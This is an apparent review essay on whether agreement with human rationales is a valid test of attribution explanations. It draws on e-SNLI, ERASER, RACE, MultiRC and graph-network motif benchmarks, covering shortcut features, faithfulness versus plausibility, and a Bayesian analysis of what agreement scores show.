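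Fixing the length of the highlight to match human rationales makes the problem worse. If a highlight must have m words and all of them come from the hypothesis, precision and recall are equal, and the cap falls to k / m. For the toy classifier with four places to fill, a faithful attribution method gives positive scores to "outdoors" and "animals" and zero to the other nine words, so the software has to fill the last two places from a nine-way tie. If it picks "dogs" and "field", F1 is 1.0, and if it picks "There" and "are", F1 is 0.5. Random picks give 0.61 on average. This variation is unrelated to the quality of the method.

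### A reading test without the questions

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object on similar grounds to using agreement as a test. They note that researchers often defend a new attribution method by showing a heat map that matches how a person would read the text. In one example, three methods score the words in a fragment of a restaurant-style review, "used to be my favorite". The inventors of one method argued that it was best because only it marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. Other researchers compare attribution scores with sentiment tags that people gave to individual words.

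Ju and colleagues call judging attributions against human explanations the first of three logic traps, because it assumes that a neural network makes decisions the way people do. If the network relies on a correlation that makes no sense to people, a faithful attribution will make no sense to them either. Ju and colleagues therefore conclude that a mismatch with human explanations is no reason to reject an attribution, and that researchers should not use such explanations to score attribution methods.

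Their experiment uses RACE, a set of reading comprehension exercises in which a model reads a document and a question and picks one of four answers. A BERT model trained on complete exercises reached 65.7% accuracy. They then replaced every question with an empty string, and the same model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. The share was higher for answers that had been correct (68.4%) than for wrong ones (55.4%). In most of the unchanged cases, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1.

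The correct answers that the model still gives without seeing the questions make up 45% of all the exercises (0.657 × 0.684), so its accuracy without them is at least 45%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. For a large part of the test, the model can reach its usual answer from the document and the options alone.

The model may still have used the question when it had one, and relied on other cues to reach the same option when the question was missing. An empty question is also unlike anything in the training data. In more than a third of cases the answer did change, so the question often matters.

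Ju and colleagues consider it obvious that people would behave differently, but they didn't test any people. Some RACE options reveal much of the question. One of their sample exercises has the options "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent", so a reader could guess that the question is about someone's attitude. They also didn't run an attribution method on the model or compare anything with human rationales. The experiment makes it plausible that a faithful explanation would often leave out the question, but it doesn't measure how much such an explanation would differ from what people mark.

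A deletion or gradient method doesn't use human rationales, so if its scores resemble them, the resemblance may come from the model. A match can therefore be some evidence about the model, but only if the match depends on what the model does. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which this condition failed. They trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so it could do no better than guess on new ones. Many attribution methods still produced sensible-looking outlines of the digit, much like those for a network trained on the correct labels.

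Deletion tests aren't a neutral alternative to measuring agreement with human rationales, either. In another experiment, Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on film reviews, using tests that deleted words, replaced them with likely alternatives or substituted a blank padding symbol. Each method ranked first in the tests that altered the text most like its own procedure does.

### A model that answers from one sentence

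Building a model whose explanation is faithful by design can avoid the uncertainty about attribution methods. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) built one in *Why do you think that?* for MultiRC, a dataset in which a model reads a document and a question and decides whether a proposed answer is true or false. Their model makes a separate prediction from each sentence, together with the question and the answer, and keeps the prediction it is most confident in. The sentence behind that prediction serves as the explanation. All the sentences affect which one is selected, but the model computes the final label from the selected sentence alone. It may still use only a few words of that sentence.

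MultiRC's questions are meant to require several sentences, and people marked at least two for every question. A one-sentence explanation therefore can't match the whole rationale, and its F1 can't exceed 0.67 (the cap derived above, applied to sentences instead of words, with k = 1 and m ≥ 2). Yet the model reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary BERT model that read the whole document.

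Glockner and colleagues trained one version of the model without human rationales and another that learned from them which sentences to select. Only 34.6% of the sentences selected by the first version belonged to the human rationale, compared with 74.3% for the second, which had an accuracy of 69.1%. Both versions show the sentence they predicted from as their explanation. The gap in agreement therefore reflects a difference in which sentences the models used, not in how faithful their explanations are, at least at the level of sentences.

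These are averages over three training runs, and one run without rationale training went badly, which exaggerates the gap. In the best run of each version, the gap is mostly in cases where the models correctly rejected a false answer. In those cases, they had selected a marked sentence 36.2% of the time without rationale training and 80.3% with it. When they correctly accepted a true answer, the figures were 79.4% and 86.5%.

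A model can reject an answer just because it finds no support for it, and most sentences in a document provide none. Glockner and colleagues checked this by removing all the human-marked sentences and testing an ordinary BERT model on the rest. It still recognized 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones. People had marked one set of sentences per question, whichever answer the model had to judge, so their rationale for a false answer contains evidence that the model doesn't need.

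### The same argument for graph networks

Researchers studying graph neural networks encountered this problem independently of human rationales. These networks classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Researchers often test explanation methods on artificial graphs whose label depends on a small shape, or motif, planted in a larger random graph. A method scores well if it highlights the motif. Tortorella (2025) still describes comparison with such "ground-truth" explanations as the typical procedure. The motif is comparable to a human rationale because it is the reason for the label and researchers choose it without looking at the trained network.

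The objection is in the title of a paper by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. As Chaszczewicz summarizes it, they identify several ways in which the comparison goes wrong:

- A network can treat one class as the default and look for evidence only of the other, so the default class's motif plays no part in its decision.
- Part of a motif may be enough to identify the class, in which case an explanation has no reason to include the rest.
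- A trivial rule that never consults the network, such as highlighting the nearest nodes, may find the motif and score well.
- The network may be poorly trained or may have a structure that forces it to use other parts of the graph.

In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) found real examples of the first two. They built a graph network that converts into small decision trees, so anyone can read its rules. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a graph contains a cycle or a "house", a motif of five nodes. The network learned to count house nodes. If it found at least five, it answered "house", and otherwise "cycle". It classified every test graph correctly without having learned what a cycle is. A faithful explanation of the answer "cycle" should therefore credit no part of the cycle.

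The toy classifier does the same with the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch". Neither cue word is present, so the probability that the pair is not entailment is 0.731, and deleting any word doesn't change it. A person would probably mark "running" and "sitting", but the faithful highlight is empty because the answer comes from the constant −1 and the absence of both cue words.

In another dataset, the task is to find the nodes that belong to cycles attached to a tree. Apart from the tree's root, only cycle nodes have exactly two neighbors. The network learned to check whether a node's neighbors have two neighbors each, without using the whole cycle. Its explanation for a node highlights the neighbors of that node's neighbors. Müller and colleagues argue that the explanation should leave out the other cycle nodes, although the benchmark counts them as correct. Those nodes are like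 the words in a human rationale that a model does not use. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that in several popular benchmarks, a smaller part of the motif is enough to separate the classes.

Real data can have the same problem. MUTAG is a set of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, and several researchers had treated a nitro group (NO₂) as the correct explanation. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG contains this group, so it can't separate the classes. They attribute some of the confusion to researchers using a different dataset under the same name. On MUTAG itself, a simple rule that counts each atom's neighbors is 89% accurate.

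Faber and colleagues still see a role for ground truth, and according to Chaszczewicz, they also distrust deletion tests. If a class depends on motif A or motif B and a graph contains both, deleting either one changes nothing, so each wrongly appears unimportant. The same would happen with a text classifier that answers "entailment" if it finds either "animals" or "outdoors". Faber and colleagues recommend artificial data in which a successful network has to use the intended evidence. They built three such datasets, and none of the explanation methods they tested did well on all three.

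Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) follow this advice in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* with a program that generates such datasets. They state that scoring an explanation against the ground truth is incorrect if the network relies on something else. Where a label has several valid reasons, their accuracy measure compares the explanation with each one and keeps the best match. This solves the problem for reasons the dataset's creators know about, but an explanation that reveals a shortcut nobody has listed still gets a low score.

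A better response to such a mismatch is to investigate the model. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) describes a dataset built for this purpose, in which the researchers can make the background graph predict the label. They count an explanation of a network trained on the biased version as successful if it exposes the bias, whether or not it matches the motif.

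*GNNInterpreter* (2022) studied a network without knowing in advance what it had learned. The paper generated graphs that showed what the network associated with each class, and some of these differed from the true motifs. It took this as a sign that the network might be relying on features that were only partly right. To check, the paper constructed graphs that had those features but not the motif, and the network assigned many of them to the motif's class.

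## What if people highlight the same words that the shortcut uses?

The case for disagreement depends on people marking different words from the ones the shortcut uses. In NLI this is often only partly true. The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses used words like "outdoors" or "nobody" to make the intended label correct, so a word that predicts the label often also justifies it. The newsgroup classifier was different because it relied on "Posting", which is not evidence for atheism.

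If a model ignores the premise, much of its disagreement with human rationales must come from the premise words that people marked. In e-SNLI, the number of those words depends on the label, because Camburu and colleagues gave workers a different highlighting rule for each label.

### The highlighting rules, label by label

If a person marked m words and k of them are in the hypothesis, then a highlight without premise words has a recall of at most k / m and an F1 of at most 2k / (k + m), as shown above.

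| Label | Highlighting rule | Highest recall without premise words |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one premise word, hypothesis words optional | Below 1, possibly 0 |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence | Below 1, but above 0 |
| Neutral | Hypothesis words only | 1 |

One entailment pair in e-SNLI has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck". Under the rules, a worker could mark only "leans over". Then k is 0, and a faithful explanation of a hypothesis-only shortcut doesn't overlap with the human rationale. If the worker also marks "touching", F1 can reach 0.5. In a contradiction pair, a worker might mark "holds" in a premise about an adult holding a stick and "empty-handed" in the hypothesis, which limits recall to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67.

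Neutral pairs have no such limit, and the cues for this label tend to be the words that people would highlight. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote the neutral hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". The premise leaves open whether the purpose clause at the end is true. That clause is also a typical cue for "neutral", like the phrases "waiting for", "practicing for" and "is winning", which *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* lists as strong predictors of that label. A model that answers "neutral" whenever it finds such an addition can have a faithful explanation that matches the human rationale perfectly.

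This perfect match is partly a product of the instructions. Camburu and colleagues didn't let workers highlight premise words in neutral pairs, to emphasize that the relation is asymmetric and to keep workers from confusing the two sentences. The premise still matters to the label. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets with human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) argue that highlighting can't justify a neutral label. One of their examples has the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk", with "man" and "running on the sidewalk" highlighted. If the premise described a man in white shorts jogging along a sidewalk, it would entail the hypothesis, even with the same words highlighted. The original pair is neutral because the premise doesn't mention running, and workers can't highlight missing words.

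Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore advise against evaluating explanations with human highlights that aren't enough to determine the label. If evaluators ignored this advice, a premise-blind model's faithful explanations could score highest on neutral pairs, where the human highlights omit half of the evidence. An average over all three labels would hide this, so agreement on e-SNLI is easier to interpret separately for each label.

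### When "not" is both the cue and the evidence

Gururangan and colleagues illustrate the negation cue with another hypothesis about the same woman. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and the label is "contradiction". A model could get this right by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not".

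But a careful reader needs "not" too. Without it, the hypothesis would mean that the woman is taking money for her sticks, which follows from the premise. Suppose a person marks "selling" and "not". A faithful highlight for the model that relies only on "not" would include that word and miss "selling", giving it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

To find out what a model does with "not", we also have to vary the premise. If the woman is giving her sticks away, the hypothesis is true with "not" and false without it. The table shows the probability that three made-up models assign to "contradiction" for each of the four combinations.

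| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Cue model | Adding model | Comparing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| selling | with "not" | contradiction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| selling | without "not" | entailment | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| giving away | with "not" | entailment | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| giving away | without "not" | contradiction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The cue model uses only the word "not". The adding model starts at 0.2 and adds 0.3 for "selling" and 0.4 for "not", without relating the two words. The comparing model checks whether the sentences fit together.

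All three models are right about the original pair. Removing "not" lowers the outputs of both the cue model and the comparing model by 0.8, so the comprehensiveness of "not" doesn't distinguish them. Changing "selling" to "giving away" does distinguish them, because it affects only the comparing model.

The adding model is harder to detect. Like the comparing model, it uses "selling" and "not", so the two models have the same faithful highlight, which has an F1 of 1 against the human rationale. Yet the adding model gets both rows with the changed premise wrong, because it uses the highlighted words differently than the person does.

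One way to measure how a model combines two words is to change each one separately and then both together:

interaction = p(original) − p(premise word changed) − p(hypothesis word changed) + p(both changed)

This is 0 for the cue model (0.9 − 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1) and the adding model (0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2), but 1.6 for the comparing model (0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9). A model that ignores the premise always gets 0. A nonzero result doesn't prove that a model compares the sentences properly, because the result would also be nonzero for a model that had memorized "selling" and "not" as a pair, or for one that adds up evidence and converts the sum into a probability with a sigmoid.

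### Why a list of words can't express a relation

A highlight doesn't show how its words relate to each other. Camburu and colleagues make this point with the words "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". Highlighting these words could explain why "A woman is on a mountain" entails "A person is outdoors". Swapping the sentences keeps the same four words but changes the label to neutral, because a person outdoors need not be a woman on a mountain. The highlight doesn't show whether the model paired "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors", or whether it learned that the inference works in only one direction. Even highlighting the words within their sentences doesn't show whether the model used their position.

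Human highlights are ambiguous in the same way. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted the written explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict and everyday knowledge. Each pair had explanations from three workers, and in 61% of pairs those explanations used more than one kind of reasoning. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. In one case, two explanations share the highlighted words "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One relies on the idea that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other on the idea that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska. If the same highlight can reflect two different human reasons, a model's matching highlight can't show that the model uses either.

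Readers are still likely to fill in the missing reasoning. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that faithfulness alone is not enough. Even when a highlight correctly identifies what caused a decision, people can attribute human behavior to the model that it doesn't have. Someone who sees "selling" and "not" highlighted will probably assume that the model noticed the conflict between them, but the adding model didn't.

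Annotators can also record how phrases relate to each other instead of only highlighting words. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, had three annotators link phrases in the premise to phrases in the hypothesis for 3,865 SNLI pairs, and do the same for a fact-checking dataset. The annotators labeled each link as a synonym, an antonym or a hypernym (a more general term), and recorded the direction of hypernym links. A contradiction needs at least one antonym link, such as one between "women" and "men". In an entailed pair, every part of the hypothesis needs a synonym or a more specific counterpart in the premise. A neutral pair needs a hypothesis phrase that is more specific than its counterpart or has no counterpart. This format can therefore show that a counterpart is missing, which e-SNLI's highlights can't.

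Ray Choudhury and colleagues then deleted the linked phrases from the input of six fine-tuned models and measured how much confidence fell per deleted word. For short phrases, deleting those joined by the links most relevant to each label lowered confidence more than deleting random pairs in every case. It also lowered confidence more than deleting pairs with one annotated and one random phrase, except for entailment in SNLI. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions are consistent with human reasoning.

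That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. In the main comparison, each half-random pair combined the annotated premise phrase with a random hypothesis phrase. A premise-blind model would pass, because it loses its cue only when the annotated hypothesis phrase is deleted. The reverse comparison, which pairs the annotated hypothesis phrase with a random premise phrase, is better evidence that the premise matters, and the paper reports similar trends there. But the adding model would pass both comparisons, so deleting the two phrases together can show that they matter without showing that the model relates them.

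Scores for relational explanations can also be misleading because links between phrases cover more text than single words do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares three explanation formats for the language model T5 on e-SNLI. Links between phrases scored 4.82 on comprehensiveness and 1.00 on sufficiency (lower is better), while single highlighted words scored 3.81 and 4.85. But randomly chosen links between phrases scored 4.19 and 2.62, also better than the highlighted words on both measures, so some of the advantage probably comes from phrase length.

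### Is "not" a spurious feature?

If a good reader needs the word "not", it's unclear whether its correlation with contradiction is spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) call such correlations spurious in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label, because context can always change what the word contributes. Even "amazing" in a film review could follow a negation or be sarcastic. In their ideal dataset, each label is therefore equally likely given any single word, and they count any deviation as an artifact.

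For SNLI's three labels, they test each word with

z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / n)

where n is how often the word occurs and p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a particular label. Their threshold corrects for testing 28,000 words and works out at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times needs a share of about 57% to exceed it, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The test therefore flags many common words with weak correlations, including "for" and "to" for neutral. The strongest result for entailment is "there", which is also the first word of "There are animals outdoors". Few people would mark "there" as evidence, so a model that relied on it would have a faithful explanation that clearly differs from the human rationale.

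In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that a word's correlation with the label is separate from its effect on the label. In his example, the task is to identify the sentiment of sentences like "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, although replacing it with "movie" wouldn't change the label. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation, negation doesn't predict sentiment, but removing it from a sentence reverses the sentiment. Likewise, if the four combinations about the bamboo sticks are equally common, "not" occurs equally often with contradiction and entailment, but deleting it always changes the correct label.

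Eisenstein recommends focusing on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label but have no effect on it. He concedes that neither criterion explains why researchers worry about negation in particular. Negation and adjectives have the same status in his model, so singling out negation requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the difference with two probabilities:

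- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the word and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if another suitable word took the word's place.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the word would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency. They classify "not" in NLI as necessary but not sufficient for contradiction, but both probabilities depend on context. In "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", "angrily" contradicts a premise about a happy woman, and "not" is irrelevant. "Not" may also be more sufficient than their classification implies. Negating an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction, while negating a neutral one usually leaves it neutral, so with equal numbers of both, the probability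 of sufficiency would be around one half.

Joshi and colleagues consider relying on a necessary word a mistake only if the model ignores the other words it needs. Their experiments support treating necessary features differently from irrelevant ones. They removed information about particular features from a model's internal representation. Removing information about how many words the two sentences share, which is often relevant to entailment, greatly reduced accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. Removing information about an irrelevant "!!" that they had added to some hypotheses had little effect.

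Reliance on a necessary feature is also hard to measure, because testing it requires changing the context. RoBERTa correctly labeled 93.6% of non-entailed MNLI pairs with high word overlap, but only 56.2% of such pairs in HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, so the lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

Much of this dispute is about what "spurious" means. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and counted the reasons given for objecting to correlations: they fail on new data (44% of papers), are irrelevant to the task (36%), are harmful (28%), or wouldn't be used by a person (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason. If we define a shortcut as something a person wouldn't use, explanations of shortcuts disagree with people by definition,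 and the claim becomes trivial. Geirhos and colleagues avoid this by defining a shortcut as a rule that fails when the data change.

On that definition, whether the word "not" is spurious or legitimate depends on the rule that uses it. One rule, "answer contradiction if the hypothesis contains *not*", is a shortcut. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that the correlation behind it is absent from text produced under more natural conditions. Another rule, "answer contradiction if *not* denies something the premise implies", is part of the task. Both rules use "not", so a highlight that contains the word is compatible with either.

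### When a faithful explanation has to disagree

A faithful highlight must differ from the human rationale if the model uses different words from the ones people marked, and must match it if the words are the same. A match doesn't rule out a shortcut, because F1 depends only on which words are highlighted. The adding model gets a perfect score, and so can a model that ignores the premise and answers "neutral" because of the words "to help provide for her family".

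## What does agreement with human rationales measure?

Human rationales stay the same whichever model is being tested. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) therefore warns that agreement scores compare an explanation with knowledge independent of the model. Researchers have still often used agreement to judge explanation methods.

### How agreement became a test of quality

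Nobody knows a neural network's true reasons in advance, so researchers needed something else to compare explanations with. People already supply the correct labels for most language tasks, and Carton, Rathore and Tan note in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that it seems natural to treat people's reasons as authoritative too.

Computer vision may have encouraged researchers to score explanations by their agreement with human rationales. In *The XAI alignment problem*, a position paper on explainable AI (XAI), Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) point out that a heat map for an image classifier looks much like the output of a system that locates objects. Researchers score both by their overlap with regions that people marked. The marked region is the right answer for a system that locates objects, but it is the right answer for a heat map only if the classifier uses that region.

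A less formal version of the test is to show a few explanations that look sensible. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, calls this a common strategy, although several of the papers it covers warn against confusing plausibility with correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that most papers don't specify which of the two they evaluate.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) made agreement with human rationales one of five measures of explanation quality. They tested attribution methods on three kinds of neural network and three datasets, including e-SNLI. They scored agreement by average precision, which equals 1 if the method ranks every word that people marked above every other word. The other four measures were faithfulness (a deletion test), how well the importance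 scores predict the model's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. They averaged all five and concluded that gradient methods are best.

Atanasova and colleagues call agreement with human rationales a simple way to approximate an explanation's quality, but add that a high score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is faithful to the model. Their average still rewards agreement, so an explanation that faithfully reveals a shortcut loses points for disagreeing with the human rationales.

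For BERT on e-SNLI this made little difference, because the same gradient method came first on both agreement and the deletion test. On a dataset of tweets, the two measures could rank methods in opposite orders. One method approximates Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. With a convolutional network, it scored 0.789 on agreement, compared with 0.573 for random importance scores. On the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 64.7, worse than the 56.5 for random importance scores.

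### Separate scores for plausibility and faithfulness

In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues call agreement with human rationales "plausibility" and state that it doesn't establish whether the model relied on the highlighted words. They measure faithfulness separately, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and decline to treat any single score as the main one.

They compared LIME, gradients and attention on the same models. Attention is a part of a network that weights each word when combining information from a text, and researchers often read these weights as importance scores. The table shows comprehensiveness and agreement. They measured agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which also rewards ranking the marked words first. Higher is better for both measures.

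| Dataset | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: random | Compr.: attention | Compr.: LIME | Compr.: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

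Attention had the highest agreement on five of the benchmark's seven datasets but never the highest comprehensiveness, which LIME had on six. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did, yet it was best at finding words whose removal changed the model's confidence. On e-SNLI, LIME scored highest on both measures. The BoolQ figures deserve less weight because the model performed poorly on that dataset and all the comprehensiveness scores are tiny.

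### Attention in an NLI model

Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, applied the agreement test to NLI. Their recurrent network, trained on e-SNLI, reads the two sentences separately, then computes attention weights by comparing each word of one sentence with a summary of the other. On entailment pairs, the weights overlapped very little with the human highlights. Most of the weight fell on determiners, punctuation and similar items, while people mostly marked nouns, verbs and adjectives.

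Nguyen and colleagues knew about SNLI's annotation artifacts and considered them useful for distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. They argue that if attention reflects the reasoning of a model that relies on artifacts, it should look implausible to anyone who doesn't know about the artifacts.

However, they didn't test whether this network relies on artifacts or whether its attention is faithful. The weights don't clearly match the known cues for entailment, which are usually words like "outdoors" rather than full stops. In a recurrent network, the numbers stored at each position also carry information about the surrounding words, so a large weight on a full stop doesn't show that the network uses it. The low agreement could mean that the network has a strange strategy and its attention shows that strategy, or that its strategy is sensible and its attention is unfaithful.

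They also built a formula that scores each word by how close its meaning is to the words in the other sentence. It uses only the two sentences and general-purpose word vectors, which represent meanings as lists of numbers. Its scores matched the human highlights better than attention did, with a correlation of about 0.52. If we ranked explanations of the network by agreement alone, the formula would rank above attention, even though it contains no information about what the network does.

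### Human rationales as explanations of a model

If human rationales correctly explained every accurate model, they should score well in deletion tests. Carton and colleagues checked this on six datasets by treating the human highlights as explanations of four kinds of model. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, reversing the sign of sufficiency so that 1 is the best score on both.

RoBERTa was the most accurate of these models. On e-SNLI, the human highlights had a sufficiency of 0.77, so keeping only those words lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.23 on average. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 across the six datasets and was highest for e-SNLI. Greater accuracy didn't make the human highlights more sufficient. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler.

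In one e-SNLI pair, a man sits on a couch in the premise and is laying down on it in the hypothesis. People marked "sits" and "laying". Deleting these words removed almost all of the model's support for its answer (a comprehensiveness of 0.999), but the two words alone provided almost no support (a sufficiency of 0.002). Carton and colleagues attribute the low sufficiency to the model not having learned that sitting and lying conflict. It may also be low because two isolated words look nothing like the training data.

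To separate these explanations, they trained a new RoBERTa model on the highlighted words alone. On e-SNLI, it classified these fragments much more accurately than the original model did, so unfamiliar input probably explains part of the low sufficiency. But the new model may also have learned a shortcut from the highlighting itself. People marked close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs and only 16% in neutral pairs, where they couldn't mark the premise, so the number and position of the remaining words help reveal the label.

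Low scores on these tests therefore don't prove that a model relies on shortcuts. Carton and colleagues give two general causes of low scores. People may leave out relevant evidence, or the model may use the evidence badly, perhaps because it has learned spurious associations. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers can't simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

### Keeping people out of faithfulness tests

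Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude both human judgement and correct labels from tests of faithfulness. Since people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, they also can't write a set of true explanations to compare against.

A test's reliance on correct labels can go unnoticed, as the study by Atanasova and colleagues shows. For their agreement score, they computed each word's importance to the correct label, even when the model had chosen another. When the model was wrong, they therefore compared the human rationale with an explanation of an answer the model had rejected. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, relying on correct labels shifts a test towards measuring what the model should do, and so towards measuring plausibility.

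They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

### Four cases

An agreement score depends on which evidence the model uses and whether the explanation method (the explainer) reports it faithfully, and we usually don't know either. Suppose the model uses either the words in the human rationale or a shortcut made of different words.

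| | Faithful explainer | Unfaithful explainer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the human evidence** | The explanation agrees with people and is true. | The explanation may agree, but only by luck. |
| **Model uses a shortcut** | The explanation disagrees and is true. | The explanation may agree and hide the shortcut. |

Disagreement can therefore mean that the model, the explainer, or both are at fault. *Towards Transparent AI* cites earlier work that makes the same point about explanations that seem unreasonable.

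An explanation is most dangerous when it agrees with human rationales but hides a shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In their hypothetical model, a selector that has learned to imitate human highlights picks words from the review, and a classifier labels the review from those words alone. The selector could decide on "negative" because of the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed", which few readers would question. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the model's answer, but readers could not tell this from the highlight.

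To calculate how much agreement should affect our confidence in an explainer, we need three probabilities:

- *q* is the probability that the explainer is faithful, before we see any agreement score.
- *m* is the probability that the model uses the human evidence.
- *u* is the probability that an unfaithful explainer produces something that agrees with people.

A faithful explainer agrees only if the model uses the human evidence, so an explanation is faithful and in agreement with probability *qm*. It is unfaithful and in agreement with probability (1 − *q*)*u*. Bayes' theorem then gives

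P(faithful given agreement) = qm / (qm + (1 − q)u)

This is higher than *q* only if *m* is greater than *u*, so agreement is evidence that an explainer is faithful only if models use the evidence humans cite more often than unfaithful explainers highlight it.

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *m* is 0.4 and *u* is 0.8. Out of 100 explanations, 50 come from faithful explainers, and 20 of these agree with people. Of the 50 unfaithful ones, 40 agree. Only 20 of the 60 explanations that agree are faithful, so selecting for agreement lowers the probability that an explanation is faithful from 0.5 to 0.33. Of the 40 that disagree, 30 are faithful, a probability of 0.75.

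These numbers are made up, and the formula treats agreement, faithfulness and the use of human evidence as yes-or-no, though all three come in degrees. It also assumes the explainer is equally likely to be faithful whatever evidence the model uses, but some strategies are probably easier to explain than others.

The assumption that a faithful explainer never agrees with people when the model uses a shortcut is often false in NLI, because people may mark the cue word themselves. If a faithful explanation of a shortcut agreed with people half of the time, *m* would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The probability of faithfulness after agreement would then be 0.47, still slightly below its value before we observed agreement.

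Experiments that change the premise give a rough idea of *m*, though a model can use the premise differently from the way people do. There is less evidence about *u*, but Nguyen and colleagues' word-similarity formula shows that an explainer can match human rationales to some extent without using the model.

Atanasova and colleagues also measured agreement for untrained networks. For a recurrent network on e-SNLI, a gradient method scored 0.502 after training and 0.411 before it, while random importance scores got 0.297. More than half of the advantage over random scores was therefore present before training. For BERT, the same method scored 0.614 after training and 0.255 before, so its agreement did depend on training. This comparison takes little compute, and without it we can't tell how much of an agreement score comes from the text and the structure of the network.

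### Using agreement to judge the model

Agreement is more useful for judging the model when there is already good evidence that the explainer is faithful. If we also assume that an unfaithful explainer is equally likely to look human whatever the model uses, then

P(model uses human evidence given agreement) = m(q + (1 − q)u) / (qm + (1 − q)u)

With the same numbers as before, agreement raises the probability that the model uses the human evidence from 0.4 to 0.6. The probability rises to 0.89 if *q* is 0.9 and to 1 if the explainer is certainly faithful, but stays at 0.4 if the explainer is certainly unfaithful. Evidence about *q* has to come from deletion tests or tests with a known shortcut, because agreement alone can't provide it.

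*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph neural networks, uses plausibility, or agreement with human rationales, to test whether a network is right for the right reasons. It measures the faithfulness of explainers separately. For the plausibility test, Rathee and colleagues turned film reviews into graphs of words and compared explanations of four networks with human highlights.

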